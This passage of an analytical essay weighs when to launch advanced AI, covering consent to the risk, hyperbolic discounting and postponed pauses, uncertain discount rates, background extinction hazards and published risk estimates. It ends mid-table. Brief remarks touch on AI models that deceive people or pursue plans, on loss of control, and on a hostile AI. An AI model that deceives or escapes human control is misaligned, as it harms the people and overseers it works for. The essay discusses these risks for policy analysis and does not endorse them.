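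People disagree about how strong this concern is. One commenter who defended Bostrom argued that falling birth rates and spending habits show that people care mostly about themselves and their living families. But the survey that Shulman and Thornley cite suggests that these choices may be a poor guide to what people would want if they thought carefully about extinction.

Haggstrom also doubts that people value their own lives the way the model assumes. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept a 20% risk, or even a 1% risk, of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for a chance to live to 1,000. He gives no survey evidence for this, and seriously ill people might answer differently. But if he is right, launching on the basis of average life expectancy would override what people want for what someone else considers their own good.

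### Consent to the risk

Haggstrom considers consent the most serious omission. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he thinks may go too far. But he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

A LessWrong commenter similarly objected that in Bostrom's surgery analogy, a planner decides when to operate without asking the patient. Bostrom replied that patients presumably make the final decision themselves, and that working out the pros and cons can help them no matter who decides. He also expects that the decision about AI will not be made in the best or most legitimate way, so he thinks it is useful to ask what different people should push for.

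The reply separates the question of what would be best for people from the question of who may decide, but it does not answer the second. A patient who refuses surgery avoids its risks, but nobody can opt out of a failed launch. At Bostrom's undiscounted cutoff of 9.8%, a launch would kill about 800 million people in expectation, and it would endanger those who voted against it as much as those who voted for it.

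People who would die during a delay have not consented to that either, so a vote for delay also harms the outvoted minority. But many people think it is worse to expose someone to a new danger than to fail to save them from an existing one. Anyone who agrees should require a lower launch risk than the level that maximizes average lifespan.

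## Hyperbolic discounting and decisions that keep being postponed

Even if everyone alive agreed to a plan to pause or launch AI, they might not carry it out. If they discount hyperbolically, they may want to postpone it again when the planned date arrives.

### Weights that fall fast, then slowly

The simplest hyperbolic weight for welfare t years from now is

1 / (1 + kt)

Here k sets how steeply the weights fall at first, not how much AI would improve life. The discount rate at date t is k/(1 + kt). If k is 5%, the rate starts at 5% a year and drops to 2.5% after 20 years and 0.8% after 100.

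Economists often use a second form, called quasi-hyperbolic, because it is easier to calculate with. The present counts in full, and welfare t years later gets the weight

β / (1 + ρ)^t

where β is below 1. The factor β marks everything down once for not being now, and after that the weights fall at a constant rate. In 1997 the economist David Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, illustrated this form with β = 0.6 and a later rate of about 1%. The last column below uses his values.

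| Years from now | Constant 5% | Hyperbolic, k = 5% | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, ρ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 500 | practically zero | 0.04 | 0.004 |

A hyperbolic discounter whose rate starts at 5% a year cares far more about the distant future than someone who discounts at a constant 5%. Suppose life with AI would be incomparably better than life now, the launch risk is low, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year both before and after the launch. Cutting the launch risk by one percentage point is then worth a delay of about eight months to the hyperbolic discounter, but less than two and a half months to the constant discounter.

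### Why only a constant rate keeps plans consistent

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that if people weight benefits by how far away they are from the moment of choice, they will keep to their plans only if the weights are exponential. Suppose the present has weight 1, next year has weight w₁, and the year after has weight w₂. Someone choosing today between benefits in those two years compares them using the ratio w₂/w₁. A year from now, the same two years will be the present and the next year, so the ratio will be w₁/1. For the choice never to change, the two ratios must be equal, so w₂ must be the square of w₁. Repeating the argument makes w₃ its cube, and so on. Equal weights for all dates also meet this condition, with w₁ equal to 1.

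Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, people's preferences change as time passes. With β = 0.6 and no other discounting, the next two years each have a weight of 0.6, so people planning today value them equally. When the first of those years arrives, its weight rises to 1 while the second's stays at 0.6, so people then favour the first by five to three.

The proof doesn't cover weights attached to calendar dates. Strotz gave the example of drinking champagne on 26 September. If he values it because that day is his birthday, its weight stays the same as the day approaches, and he has no reason to change his plans. He may have a reason to change them if he values it more merely because the day is getting closer.

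### An act always planned for next year

Suppose an act lowers welfare by 10 units now and raises it by 15 next year. With β = 0.6 and no other discounting, acting today is worth −10 + 0.6 × 15 = −1, so the planner refuses. Acting next year is worth 0.6 × (−10 + 15) = 3, so the planner approves the act for next year. When next year comes, the loss is immediate again, so acting is again worth −1. The planner keeps postponing the act and never carries it out, despite never rejecting it permanently.

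People who discount hyperbolically keep postponing a pause in AI and never start it, because the pause would delay cures and income now and make the launch safer only later. If AI is already paused, they never end the pause, because launching brings immediate danger and a better life only afterwards. Hyperbolic discounting therefore leads people to continue whatever they are already doing, as long as changing course hurts first and helps later, rather than favouring one side of the argument about slowing AI.

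The launch model shows how large the effect might be in each case. Suppose β = 0.6, ρ = 1%, the background hazard is 0.1%, the launch risk is low, and the AI system would make life incomparably better from the day of its launch. People deciding well in advance would approve a one-year pause if it cut the launch risk by more than about 1.1 percentage points. Once the system is ready, this year's benefits count in full and all later benefits are multiplied by 0.6, so people would approve the pause only if it cut the risk by more than about 1.8 points. They would therefore schedule a pause that cut the risk by 1.5 points and then cancel it on the day. After the launch, it would be too late to reinstate the pause.

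In the opposite case, suppose safety research has stopped making progress with the launch risk at 20%, and the benefits of a launch begin a year after it. Launching today instead of next year carries a 20% chance of losing this year of life and an 80% chance of gaining one more year of improved life. With no discounting except β, people planning ahead will favour a launch if AI would make life more than 25% better. On the day, they will go through with it only if the improvement is more than 42%. They would postpone forever only if the improvement lay between those two figures, a fairly narrow range. Dread of the launch, or fear of being blamed for it, would add to the immediate downside and make postponement more likely.

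Bostrom raises the possibility of endless postponement in a footnote to his paper on timing. He compares people deciding whether to launch to a swimmer who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate could explain the swimmer's hesitation only if it were about 50% a minute, a rate nobody applies to anything else. When the launch date arrives, people may similarly think "not today", set a new date, and think the same again when it comes.

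The footnote describes a second mechanism, which does not depend on hyperbolic discounting. If the people who control the launch were never very old or very sick, it would be in their own interest to wait for decades. By the time they wanted to launch, a younger group with its own reasons to wait might have replaced them.

Under the formula for existing people in the previous section, this would lengthen the delay but would not usually make it endless. The risk cutoff depends on the yearly chance of dying of whoever is in charge, not on the date, so a launch risk that keeps falling eventually reaches it. Endless delay is more likely if safety research stalls while the risk is still high. With the risk stuck at 80%, no discounting, and life no better with AI, anyone whose yearly chance of dying is below 0.36% would rather wait. People in rich countries reach that level at around 50. A committee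 that always replaced its members before that age would never launch, even though every member would eventually have favoured launching if they had stayed on. However, political leaders are often older than 50, and if AI made life twice as good, the level would fall to 0.18%.

Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless postponement of either kind. He is more worried about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. These models cannot show how often real pauses outlast their purpose.

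### Generations that each favour themselves

Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the β form in 1968 to describe saving by successive generations rather than one person's lapses. The scientific background to Phelps's Nobel Prize (2006) illustrates their idea with a family. A parent cares equally about a child's and a grandchild's consumption, but more about their own. The child likewise cares more about their own consumption than about their descendants'. The parent therefore wants the child to save more for the grandchild than the child will choose to.

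Phelps and Pollak showed that a policy forcing every generation to save more could make all of them better off. Suppose, as before, that each generation can give up 10 to provide 15 for the next. A generation that gives on its own loses 10 and values the gain to its children at 9, so it keeps its money. Now suppose a rule makes every generation give. The first still loses 10, but each later one receives 15 and gives 10, a net gain of 5, which the first generation values at 3. Once the rule binds four later generations, the first values their combined gains at 12, more than the 10 it loses, so it prefers the rule to no rule. The later generations gain even more, since they receive as well as give.

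The same structure could apply to caution with dangerous technology. A generation might be unwilling to be careful if it were the only one, but willing if later generations would be careful too. But it can't make its descendants continue, and if it expects them to stop, it has less reason to begin.

### Evidence that people discount this way

In *Golden Eggs*, Laibson cites experiments from 1961 onwards in which animals, and later people, discounted short delays much more steeply than long ones. He also notes that people often pay to restrict their own choices, which a consistent planner would have no reason to do. At the end of 1994, American households held $28.5 trillion in assets, more than two-thirds of it in forms that are hard to spend quickly, such as pensions and homes. But people also buy homes to live in and pensions to reduce their taxes, which weakens the evidence that they hold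 these assets to restrict their spending.

The study most relevant to future generations is *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994), which surveyed about 3,000 American households. Respondents chose between a programme that would save 100 lives now and one that would save a different number later. The table shows how many later lives the median respondent considered equivalent to one life saved today, the constant discount rate that would produce each answer, and the value of k that would produce it under hyperbolic weights.

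| Delay | Later lives equivalent to one today | Constant yearly rate | Hyperbolic k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% | 0.26 |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.2% | 0.20 |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% | 0.43 |

The paper reports the last rate as 3.4%, but 44 lives in 100 years imply about 3.8%. Either way, no constant rate comes close to fitting all three answers. Someone who applied the five-year rate for a century would want 17 million lives saved for each one given up today. A hyperbola fits much better, though k still varies by a factor of about two.

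The medians don't show how much respondents disagreed. In the same surveys, 47% preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 in a century, while about 10% would have saved fewer people in the future rather than more people today.

The reasons respondents gave also cast doubt on whether these answers measure how much they care about future people. In a poll in the Washington area, about 31% of those who always chose to save lives now said technological progress would provide ways to save people later, and 15% said the future was uncertain. These respondents may have doubted that the later programme would be needed, or that it would work. Almost 32% said one should live day by day, which sounds more like true time preference.

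Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, tested how much the wording of the question matters by giving 401 people different versions. The results varied widely because some versions made people think of considerations such as uncertainty and others did not. In many versions, respondents showed no preference for present generations over future ones. Taking a discount rate for AI policy from the earlier surveys would therefore be unwise.

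Cropper and colleagues also asked different groups about different delays, and asked each group only once. The answers suggest that people use lower rates for longer delays, but don't show that the same people would abandon a plan as its date approached. Researchers would have to question the same people again years later to find that out.

### Committing in advance

Strotz described two strategies for people who expect to change their minds. They can commit themselves by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. Or they can plan consistently, which means choosing the best plan they will actually follow. In the example of the act that takes 10 units and returns 15, consistent planning spares people a false hope, but only a commitment gets the act done. The penalty can be small, because next year's planner will be only 1 unit short of wanting to act, so an immediate fine of slightly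 more than 1 unit would be enough.

Such penalties are hard to make binding. Laibson points out that a person who signs a contract forcing them to save can later renegotiate it, and that American courts generally refuse to enforce penalties larger than the other side's actual loss. The problem is worse for a government, because it can usually repeal its own laws. An agreement between several governments is harder to undo, since one of them cannot change the terms alone.

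A deadline is enough to overcome a milder form of postponement. Suppose the act brings 20 instead of 15. Acting today is then worth −10 + 12 = 2, but acting next year seems to be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. People who wrongly expect to act next year will put it off every year, but they would act if this were their last chance. If the act brought only 15, they would refuse even then. A launch date can serve as a deadline for a pause. If a pause seems worthwhile even when it must start immediately, people may begin it at the last moment, which is also when Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive.

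An expiry date is meant to stop a pause from lasting forever by ending it unless somebody decides to renew it. Without one, the pause continues until somebody decides to end it, so putting off that decision prolongs the pause. The date helps against inertia and against officials who want to avoid blame for a decision. It does little if the people who would have postponed the launch can renew the pause just as easily. Requiring several governments to agree to each renewal would make the date more binding, though it might also end a pause that was still needed.

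Bostrom describes one kind of pause that ends without anyone having to decide to end it. A company ahead of its rivals can use its lead for extra safety work, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. He adds that leads are currently only a few months.

The other main device is to fix the conditions for release in advance, for example by requiring an AI system to pass certain safety tests before its developer can deploy it. Strotz thought that people rarely commit themselves because they want to keep their options open in an uncertain future. A release condition lets them act on what they learn about the danger but makes it harder to act on mere impatience or dread. Bostrom considers such a rule better in theory than an outright ban, but doubts that regulators could state sensible criteria precisely enough. If the criteria are vague, whoever is in charge at the time can still choose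 to pass the system or delay it another year.

Conditions can also be impossible to meet. A rule that required proof of perfect safety would turn a pause into a permanent ban, even if everyone who voted for it had wanted only a delay. A commitment against postponement would therefore have to state the highest acceptable launch risk and what evidence would show that a system was below it.

Strotz suggested a test for which commitments deserve respect. He trusted people to divide resources between two dates at least a couple of years away, since neither date offers immediate satisfaction, but not to make commitments that satisfy them now and leave them worse off later. By this test, leaders who agree in 2026 on the conditions for a launch in 2030 are in a better position to judge than leaders who must decide on the day of the launch. But AI may develop too quickly for leaders to decide that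 far ahead, and those who do will know less about the system.

### Whether these preferences should count

If a person's preferences change merely because a date has come closer, it is unclear which preferences a government should respect. Strotz compared a person planning over time to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate, each with his own favourites. He thought it made no sense to tell a government simply to follow what people want, because the same person wants different things at different dates, and that the ethical questions might have no answer.

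A government can support a rule without deciding whose preferences are right if the rule would make every generation better off by its own standards, as in the example of giving 10 to provide 15. The decision is harder when present people gain from impatience and later people lose.

Present bias between generations need not be a mistake. In his 1995 lecture *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, Arrow argued that people have a duty to treat all generations equally but need not sacrifice themselves completely to fulfil it. A generation may therefore give its own welfare more weight than that of later generations, while treating all distant generations alike. Its children will favour themselves in the same way and disagree with their parents' plans. Neither generation is being inconsistent, because they are different people with different loyalties,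 as Mogensen said of kinship.

Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, go further and argue that anyone who cares about their overall well-being in all future periods, and not only about momentary pleasure, must be time-inconsistent. An example with generations shows how this can happen. Suppose we care half as much about our children's well-being as about our own enjoyment, a quarter as much about our grandchildren's, an eighth as much about the next generation's, and so on, and that everyone's well-being depends partly on their own descendants' well-being in the same proportions. Our grandchildren's enjoyment then matters to us directly, with a weight of 1/4, and again through our children's concern for them, with a weight of 1/2 × 1/2. The total is 1/2, which is also the weight on our children's enjoyment. Every later generation gets a weight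 of 1/2 too, so this is the β form with β = 0.5 and no further discounting.

A society can also become present-biased even when none of its members are. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2015) refer to the common view that this happens whenever a government combines the preferences of people with different discount rates. If half the population discounts the future at 5% a year and half not at all, the average weight on the future falls by about 2.4% in the first year but never drops below one half, because the patient half always counts the future in full. Uncertainty about the right discount rate can produce a similar decline.

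Arrow observed that if each generation gives all later ones the same reduced weight, generations could save as though they discounted at a constant rate, because each knows that the next will favour itself. In a simple model where capital earns 5% a year, η is 1.5 and generations are 30 years apart, a weight of one half leads to the same saving as a pure time preference rate of about 0.9% a year, close to the 1% that Arrow tentatively recommended.

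That rate should not be applied to AI, however. It describes how generations save when each can spend what the last one left, and Arrow excluded irreversible investments from his analysis. No later generation can undo extinction. If humanity would otherwise last a million years at its present size and quality of life, people who give later generations half the weight they give themselves value that future at about 500,000 years of present welfare. Discounting at ρ = 1% reduces that value to only 100 years. People with Arrow's preferences could therefore save as if they were fairly impatient and still accept a very long delay to make AI safer.

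The defence of step-like concern may allow people to favour themselves over their great-grandchildren, but it gives them no reason to favour this year over next year, when nearly all the same people will be alive. A government could therefore give later generations a lower but constant weight, and still refuse to base the start or end of a pause on a preference for this year over next.

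## Uncertain rates and uncertain survival

A discount rate can also fall over time without anyone being impatient, because nobody knows which rate is right. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that people who are unsure of the rate should discount the near future at close to the average of the rates they think possible, and the more distant future at rates closer to the lowest. The same arithmetic applies to uncertainty about how long civilisation will last, where it matters more for AI.

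### Averaging weights instead of rates

Suppose the right discount rate for money is either 1% or 7% a year forever, and the two are equally likely. The expected worth today of a later pound is the average of its weights at the two rates, not its weight at the average rate of 4%. A pound in 100 years has a weight of 0.370 at 1% and 0.001 at 7%. The average is 0.185, which is what a constant rate of 1.7% would give. Over 300 years, the equivalent constant rate is 1.2%.

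| Years from now | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Equivalent constant rate | Rate for the next year alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.508 | 0.707 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 50 | 0.608 | 0.034 | 0.321 | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 0.051 | practically zero | 0.025 | 1.2% | 1.0% |

Damage of £1 million in 300 years is therefore worth about £25,000 today, compared with less than £8 at a constant 4%.

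The rate falls because compounding shrinks the weight of the 7% scenario in the average. That scenario supplies only about 5% of the total weight after 50 years and 0.3% after 100. From then on, the 1% scenario determines almost all of the average. The 50% chance of that scenario halves the value of the distant future once, whereas a higher rate would reduce it by more every year. Weitzman proved that the same thing happens with any number of scenarios, provided none of the rates is negative.

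He thought this explained an unease many economists feel. At a constant 4% discount rate, a disaster four centuries away matters a fiftieth as much as the same disaster three centuries away, but hardly anyone thinks about the distant future that way.

The result holds only if the uncertainty lasts. If a coin toss chose between 1% and 7% each year, high and low years would average out and the right rate would stay at about 3.9% forever. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) used two centuries of American interest rates to test how persistent the uncertainty is. In one statistical model rates could drift without limit, while in another they tended to return to an average, and the historical data were not enough to tell which model was right.

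A falling rate also does not cancel the discounting that comes before it. If we knew the rate would be 4% for the next 50 years and were unsure only about later rates, everything after year 50 would have a weight of 0.14 before any further discounting.

Weitzman also assumed that the investment is small compared with the world economy and that its payoff does not depend on how the economy performs, and neither assumption holds for a decision about advanced AI.

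### Why this differs from impatience

People who are unsure about the discount rate change their plans only when they learn something, while people who discount hyperbolically abandon theirs merely because a date has come closer.

Survival gives the clearest example. Suppose the yearly chance that civilisation ends is either 1% or 7%, and we think each is equally likely. If civilisation still exists in 50 years, the probability of the lower figure will have risen from 50% to about 96%. The survivors will then expect a hazard of about 1.3% for the following year, which is what we should expect today for that year if civilisation lasts that long. The expected hazard will have fallen, but nobody will have a reason to overturn the original plan.

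Weitzman suggested in a footnote that humans might have evolved the habit of hyperbolic discounting in response to this kind of uncertainty. That might explain the habit, but it would not justify postponing a decision without new information about it.

### The Gollier–Weitzman puzzle

In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier pointed out that an equally natural calculation gives the opposite result. Suppose a project costs £1 today and pays out in 100 years. We could instead invest the pound, which would grow to £2.70 at 1% or £868 at 7%, for an average of £435. By this test the project must pay at least £435, which corresponds to a rate of 6.3%, and over longer periods the rate rises towards 7%. Under Weitzman's average weight of 0.185, the project would have to pay only £5.40.

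The two tests conflict because Gollier's adds up pounds from worlds in which people are not equally rich. In the simplest case, there is no pure time preference and η = 1, so the rate for money equals the growth rate. In the 7% world, people will be 868 times as rich as today, and an extra pound will add 1/868 as much to their welfare as it would now. In the 1% world, it will add 1/2.7 as much. The expected welfare from a guaranteed pound in 100 years is therefore 0.185 of what a pound brings now, which is Weitzman's figure. £1 invested today would grow to £868 in one world and £2.70 in the other, and each sum would add as much welfare as £1 does today. If Gollier's test counts welfare instead of pounds, the project therefore needs to pay only £5.40 on either test.

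Gollier and Weitzman together published a resolution along these lines in 2010. Economists still disagree about the exact conditions, but most accept that lasting uncertainty about growth makes the discount rate fall with time.

### The rates governments use in 2026

Britain has used falling rates since 2003, and Freeman, Groom and Pizer note that France does too. Until this year the British schedule was 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% up to year 75 and 2.5% after that, and HM Treasury ended its calculations at 125 years.

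The government has cut the main discount rate to 3%. The University of York (2026) reported in November that the finance minister had confirmed the change in the Budget, and that ministers had accepted 15 of an independent review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. The government will review the rate every five years.

In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended a discount rate of 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. They found that ordinary fluctuations in British consumption since 1830 were too small and too brief to justify much of a decline in the rate. The possibility that growth will settle at a persistently lower level does justify the decline, and Weitzman's argument requires this lasting kind of uncertainty.

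The United States has moved in the other direction. In 2023 its guidance on regulation, Circular A-4, adopted a rate of 2%, which falls gradually to 1.1% for effects in the 2160s, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The White House budget office (OMB) reinstated the 2003 version in February 2025 on President Trump's orders, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, so agencies again use constant rates of 3% for effects on consumption and 7% for effects on investment. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* cites experts who doubt that the law allows such a change by presidential order. The OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) sets other rates for choices such as whether to lease or buy, but these do not apply to regulation.

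| Guidance | Yearly rates | Value today of 1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| UK, before the 2026 cut | 3.5%, 3%, 2.5% | 51,000 |
| UK review, ordinary projects | 3%, 2.5%, 2.25% | 78,000 |
| UK review, protection against disasters | 1.5%, 1%, 0.75% | 339,000 |
| US, consumption | 3% | 52,000 |
| US, investment | 7% | 1,200 |

The third row is the most relevant to existential risk. Freeman and Groom would apply a lower discount rate to projects that pay off mainly when society is in serious trouble, such as pandemic preparations, because help is worth most to people who have lost a great deal. AI safety research might qualify for the same reason.

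They also kept the 1% that the Treasury had added for catastrophic risk, but justified it on the grounds that a project's benefits tend to rise and fall with the economy. The Treasury's version had combined the risk of human extinction with the risks of individual death and of a project becoming obsolete, without stating how much each contributed. If the Treasury adopts the new justification, the 1% will not be an official estimate of the chance that civilisation ends.

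Even a perfect official schedule of discount rates would not determine when to launch AI. Freeman and Groom advise against using standard rates for projects that could change the economy's growth rate, and for effects more than 125 years away. In such cases, they want officials to compare total welfare directly. They consider pure time preference rates of 0 and 0.5% both plausible, and recommend 0.5%. The choice between them would change the best wait in the launch model by years or decades.

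Falling official rates can also produce the inconsistency that Ramsey described. Under the review's schedule, an official in 2026 would use a 2.5% rate to compare benefits in 2065 and 2066, while an official in 2046 would use 3% for the same two years, even if nobody had learned anything new about growth.

### Being unsure whether to discount welfare

Averaging is harder to defend for ρ than for the discount rate on money, because uncertainty about ρ is about ethics, while uncertainty about the rate on money is mostly about facts.

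Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that ρ should be 0 or 3%. The launch risk is 20%, safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, and the background hazard is 0.1%. If they use the average rate of 1.5%, they should launch at once. If they average the weights instead, as Weitzman did, they should wait about 41 years, close to the 46 years they should wait if they were certain that ρ should be zero.

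The patient view dominates because present welfare has the same weight on both views, which leaves about 31 times as much at stake in the future if ρ is zero. If we instead scaled the two views so that the whole future mattered equally on each, launching at once would again be best. We can't determine from the arithmetic which scale is fair. The claim that even a small chance of ρ = 0 is enough to justify a long delay assumes that present welfare should have the same weight on both views.

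Uncertainty about survival does not have this problem. The chance that civilisation exists in 500 years is an ordinary probability, so averaging over the possible hazards is the correct way to calculate it.

### How lasting danger shrinks the future

As in the launch model, a constant background hazard lowers the value of the future just as pure time preference does. Even with ρ = 0, a 1% chance of extinction every year means that civilisation lasts only about 100 more years on average.

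Tarsney's challenge to longtermism centres on this. Preventing a catastrophe changes the future only until some later event removes the difference. Another disaster might destroy the civilisation we saved, or, if we failed to save it, another intelligent species might eventually take its place. The yearly chance of any such event works as a discount rate, even for someone who cares equally about every generation.

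How much damage this does depends on how the population grows. If the population stays constant, the value of the future is proportional to 1/h, so a hazard ten times lower makes the future ten times as valuable. If people spread through space at a steady speed, the volume they can reach grows with the cube of time, and the value becomes proportional to 1/h^4. A hazard ten times lower then makes the future 10,000 times as valuable. Tarsney found that reasonable single estimates can favour helping people now, but a very small probability of values more favourable to the long-term future is enough to reverse that conclusion. He was uneasy about the reversal because it can depend on tiny chances of enormous benefits.

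The philosopher David Thorstad made a different argument, aimed at people who think existential risk is high. Suppose every century carries a 20% risk of extinction. Humanity can then expect to complete four more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five. If the risk is only 1% a century, removing this century's risk raises the expected number from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, because a higher risk means there is more risk to remove but a shorter expected future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly.

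A high risk of extinction therefore makes safety work astronomically valuable only if the danger is temporary. Many longtermists think it is: in their view, humanity is passing through a short period in which it is powerful enough to destroy itself but not yet able to protect itself. Thorstad replies that, for safety work to be that valuable, the period must be very short and the safety afterwards very great.

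The next table shows why, with an assumed hazard of 1% a year during the dangerous period and 0.001% a year afterwards, and no pure time preference.

| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of getting through it | Expected years of civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 37% | 37,000 |
| 200 years | 14% | 14,000 |
| 500 years | 0.7% | 770 |
| 1,000 years | 0.005% | 105 |
| Forever | 0 | 100 |

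Safety supplies nearly all the value of the future if it is one century away, but adds almost nothing if it is a thousand years away.

### Whether civilisation could become safe

Several developments could bring lasting safety. Cheap detection of new diseases and better air filtering could make engineered pandemics containable. Rival states could agree to a ban on weapons of mass destruction, enforced by AI systems that both sides had inspected. Rich societies may spend more on protection, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model. James argues in *How to address sustainability risk in a dangerous universe* that civilisation must get through its present technological stage and build self-sustaining settlements in space, so that no single disaster can end it. Settlements would help most against asteroids and disease, and much less against a hostile AI that could follow people there.

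There are also serious reasons to doubt that the hazard will ever approach zero. People do not forget how to make nuclear weapons or dangerous viruses. Inventors keep adding new threats, and old ones become cheaper, so more people can cause harm. A bigger civilisation may have more laboratories where an accident could happen and more armed rivals. An AI system that was safe when its developers launched it might later be stolen or altered.

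But the case for protecting the future does not depend on confidence that civilisation will become safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it soon becomes safe, with a hazard of one in a million a year, and a 50% chance that it faces a 1% hazard forever. The safe future would last a million years on average and the dangerous one 100 years, so the expected length is about 500,000 years. This preserves about half the value of a certainly safe future, and more than 99.9% of the remaining value comes from the safe scenario. Averaging the two hazards would give about 0.5% a year and a future of only 200 years, which is 2,500 times too short. Weitzman warned against the same mistake with interest rates.

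Even with only a 1% chance of reaching lasting safety, civilisation could expect to survive about 10,000 years. The figure falls to 200 years only for someone 99.99% sure that lasting safety is impossible, and no argument about lingering threats comes close to justifying that confidence. Thorstad's argument is stronger against the other assumption, that the safe state would be safe enough. If "safe" meant a hazard of 0.1% a year, a 50% chance of reaching it would give an expected future of only 550 years.

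Anyone who also discounts welfare can largely ignore the dispute. The table shows how many years of present welfare a one-percentage-point cut in today's risk of extinction is worth.

| ρ | Permanent 1% hazard | Even chance of lasting safety | Certain safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 5.4 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

Moving from certain danger to certain safety doubles the value of the cut at ρ = 1% but multiplies it by 10,000 at ρ = 0. People who give all generations equal weight therefore have far more reason to care whether the danger can end.

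### Counting the same danger twice

The launch risk itself does not belong in the discount rate, and including it can greatly understate the value of reducing that risk. Suppose a government with no time preference faces a background hazard of 0.1% a year and a 20% launch risk. Cutting the launch risk by one percentage point is worth ten years of present welfare. If an official instead spreads the launch risk over the next 20 years, at about 1.1% a year, and adds it to the discount rate, the same cut appears to be worth only about ten months. With a 50% launch risk, it would appear to be worth less than four months.

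There would seem to be less reason to make a launch safer when it is more dangerous, which is absurd. The official has counted the danger twice, since the value of a launch already includes the factor 1 − p. The official has also treated a one-time danger as permanent and applied it to futures in which the government prevents the catastrophe. A health ministry would make the same error if it judged a vaccine programme using a discount rate that included deaths from the disease.

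Which dangers count as background risk, and so belong in the discount rate, depends on who is deciding. For a company that cannot influence its rivals, the risk from their systems is background risk. A group of governments that could stop every developer should leave the same risk out of the rate, because that risk depends on what the group decides.

### Dangers that safe AI would remove

The hope for lasting safety also affects how long to delay AI, because a well-aligned system might end the other dangers, which a delay would prolong.

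The table compares an AI system that leaves the background hazard unchanged with one that reduces it to almost nothing. In both cases, the system makes life twice as good, ρ is zero and the launch risk is 20% today. Safety research removes 20% of the remaining risk each year under fast progress and 5% under slow progress.

| Background hazard | Safety progress | Best wait if AI leaves the hazard unchanged | Best wait if AI ends it |
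|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Fast | 20 years | 17 years |
| 0.1% | Slow | 59 years | 46 years |
| 1% | Fast | 10 years | 7 years |
| 1% | Slow | 17 years | 4 years |

Waiting to launch AI puts more at risk if AI would end the hazard, because a disaster during the wait would then destroy a long future, and the years people live while waiting are trivial by comparison. If AI would leave the hazard unchanged, civilisation will probably not last long whether the launch is today or in ten years, so the years spent waiting are a noticeable part of the future people can expect. With a 1% hazard and slow progress, the best wait is 17 years if AI leaves the hazard unchanged and 4 years if AI ends it.

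A longtermist who thinks the future's value depends on humanity eventually becoming safe has reason to reach that safety soon, but also to be careful on the way. These aims conflict less if arms control and pandemic protection can reduce other dangers without the help of advanced AI.

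## How much safety a delay buys and whether a pause would end

Two people who agree on the discount rate and the background hazard can still disagree about slowing AI, because they may differ over how much safer a delay would make the launch or whether a pause would ever end. Experts have often estimated how large the danger is, but rarely how quickly waiting would reduce it.

### How large people think the risk is

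According to the newsletter post *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of losing control of AI within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If people would lose control only to a superintelligence, these figures imply that a rushed launch carries a risk of more than 30%. The newsletter paraphrases his view as a 50% chance of disaster if development continues as fast as possible.

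Other estimates are lower or cover longer periods. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites a 2024 survey of AI researchers in which the median probability of extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5–10%. The average was 15–20% because a minority gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade above 10%. A month earlier, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from its own models from "very low" to "low". That rating is compatible with Coxon's estimate because Anthropic was assessing the models it already had.

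These risk estimates are personal judgements, and even an accurate one would not be enough to decide whether to wait. Suppose two people agree that launching today carries a 20% risk. If one thinks the danger comes from flaws that researchers could fix in two years, and the other thinks nobody knows how to begin fixing them, they should give opposite advice at most discount rates.

### How much of it a year removes

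In 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers had little to study when models were too weak to deceive people or pursue plans in any serious way. He compares safety research on those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he expects a year of safety research to achieve far more now.

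Without any measurements to go on, one supporter of a longer pause guessed in an online debate that a well-timed five-year pause would halve the risk, because it would allow much more safety work before the launch. An opponent, also without measurements, doubted that even a long, well-timed delay would remove more than a tiny part of the risk.

The table shows what each belief implies, assuming a 20% launch risk and a background hazard of 0.1% a year. The first row is one way to quantify Amodei's optimism, and the last row is a version of the opponent's doubt.

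| How fast waiting lowers the risk | Best wait, ρ = 0 | Best wait, ρ = 1% | Best wait, ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
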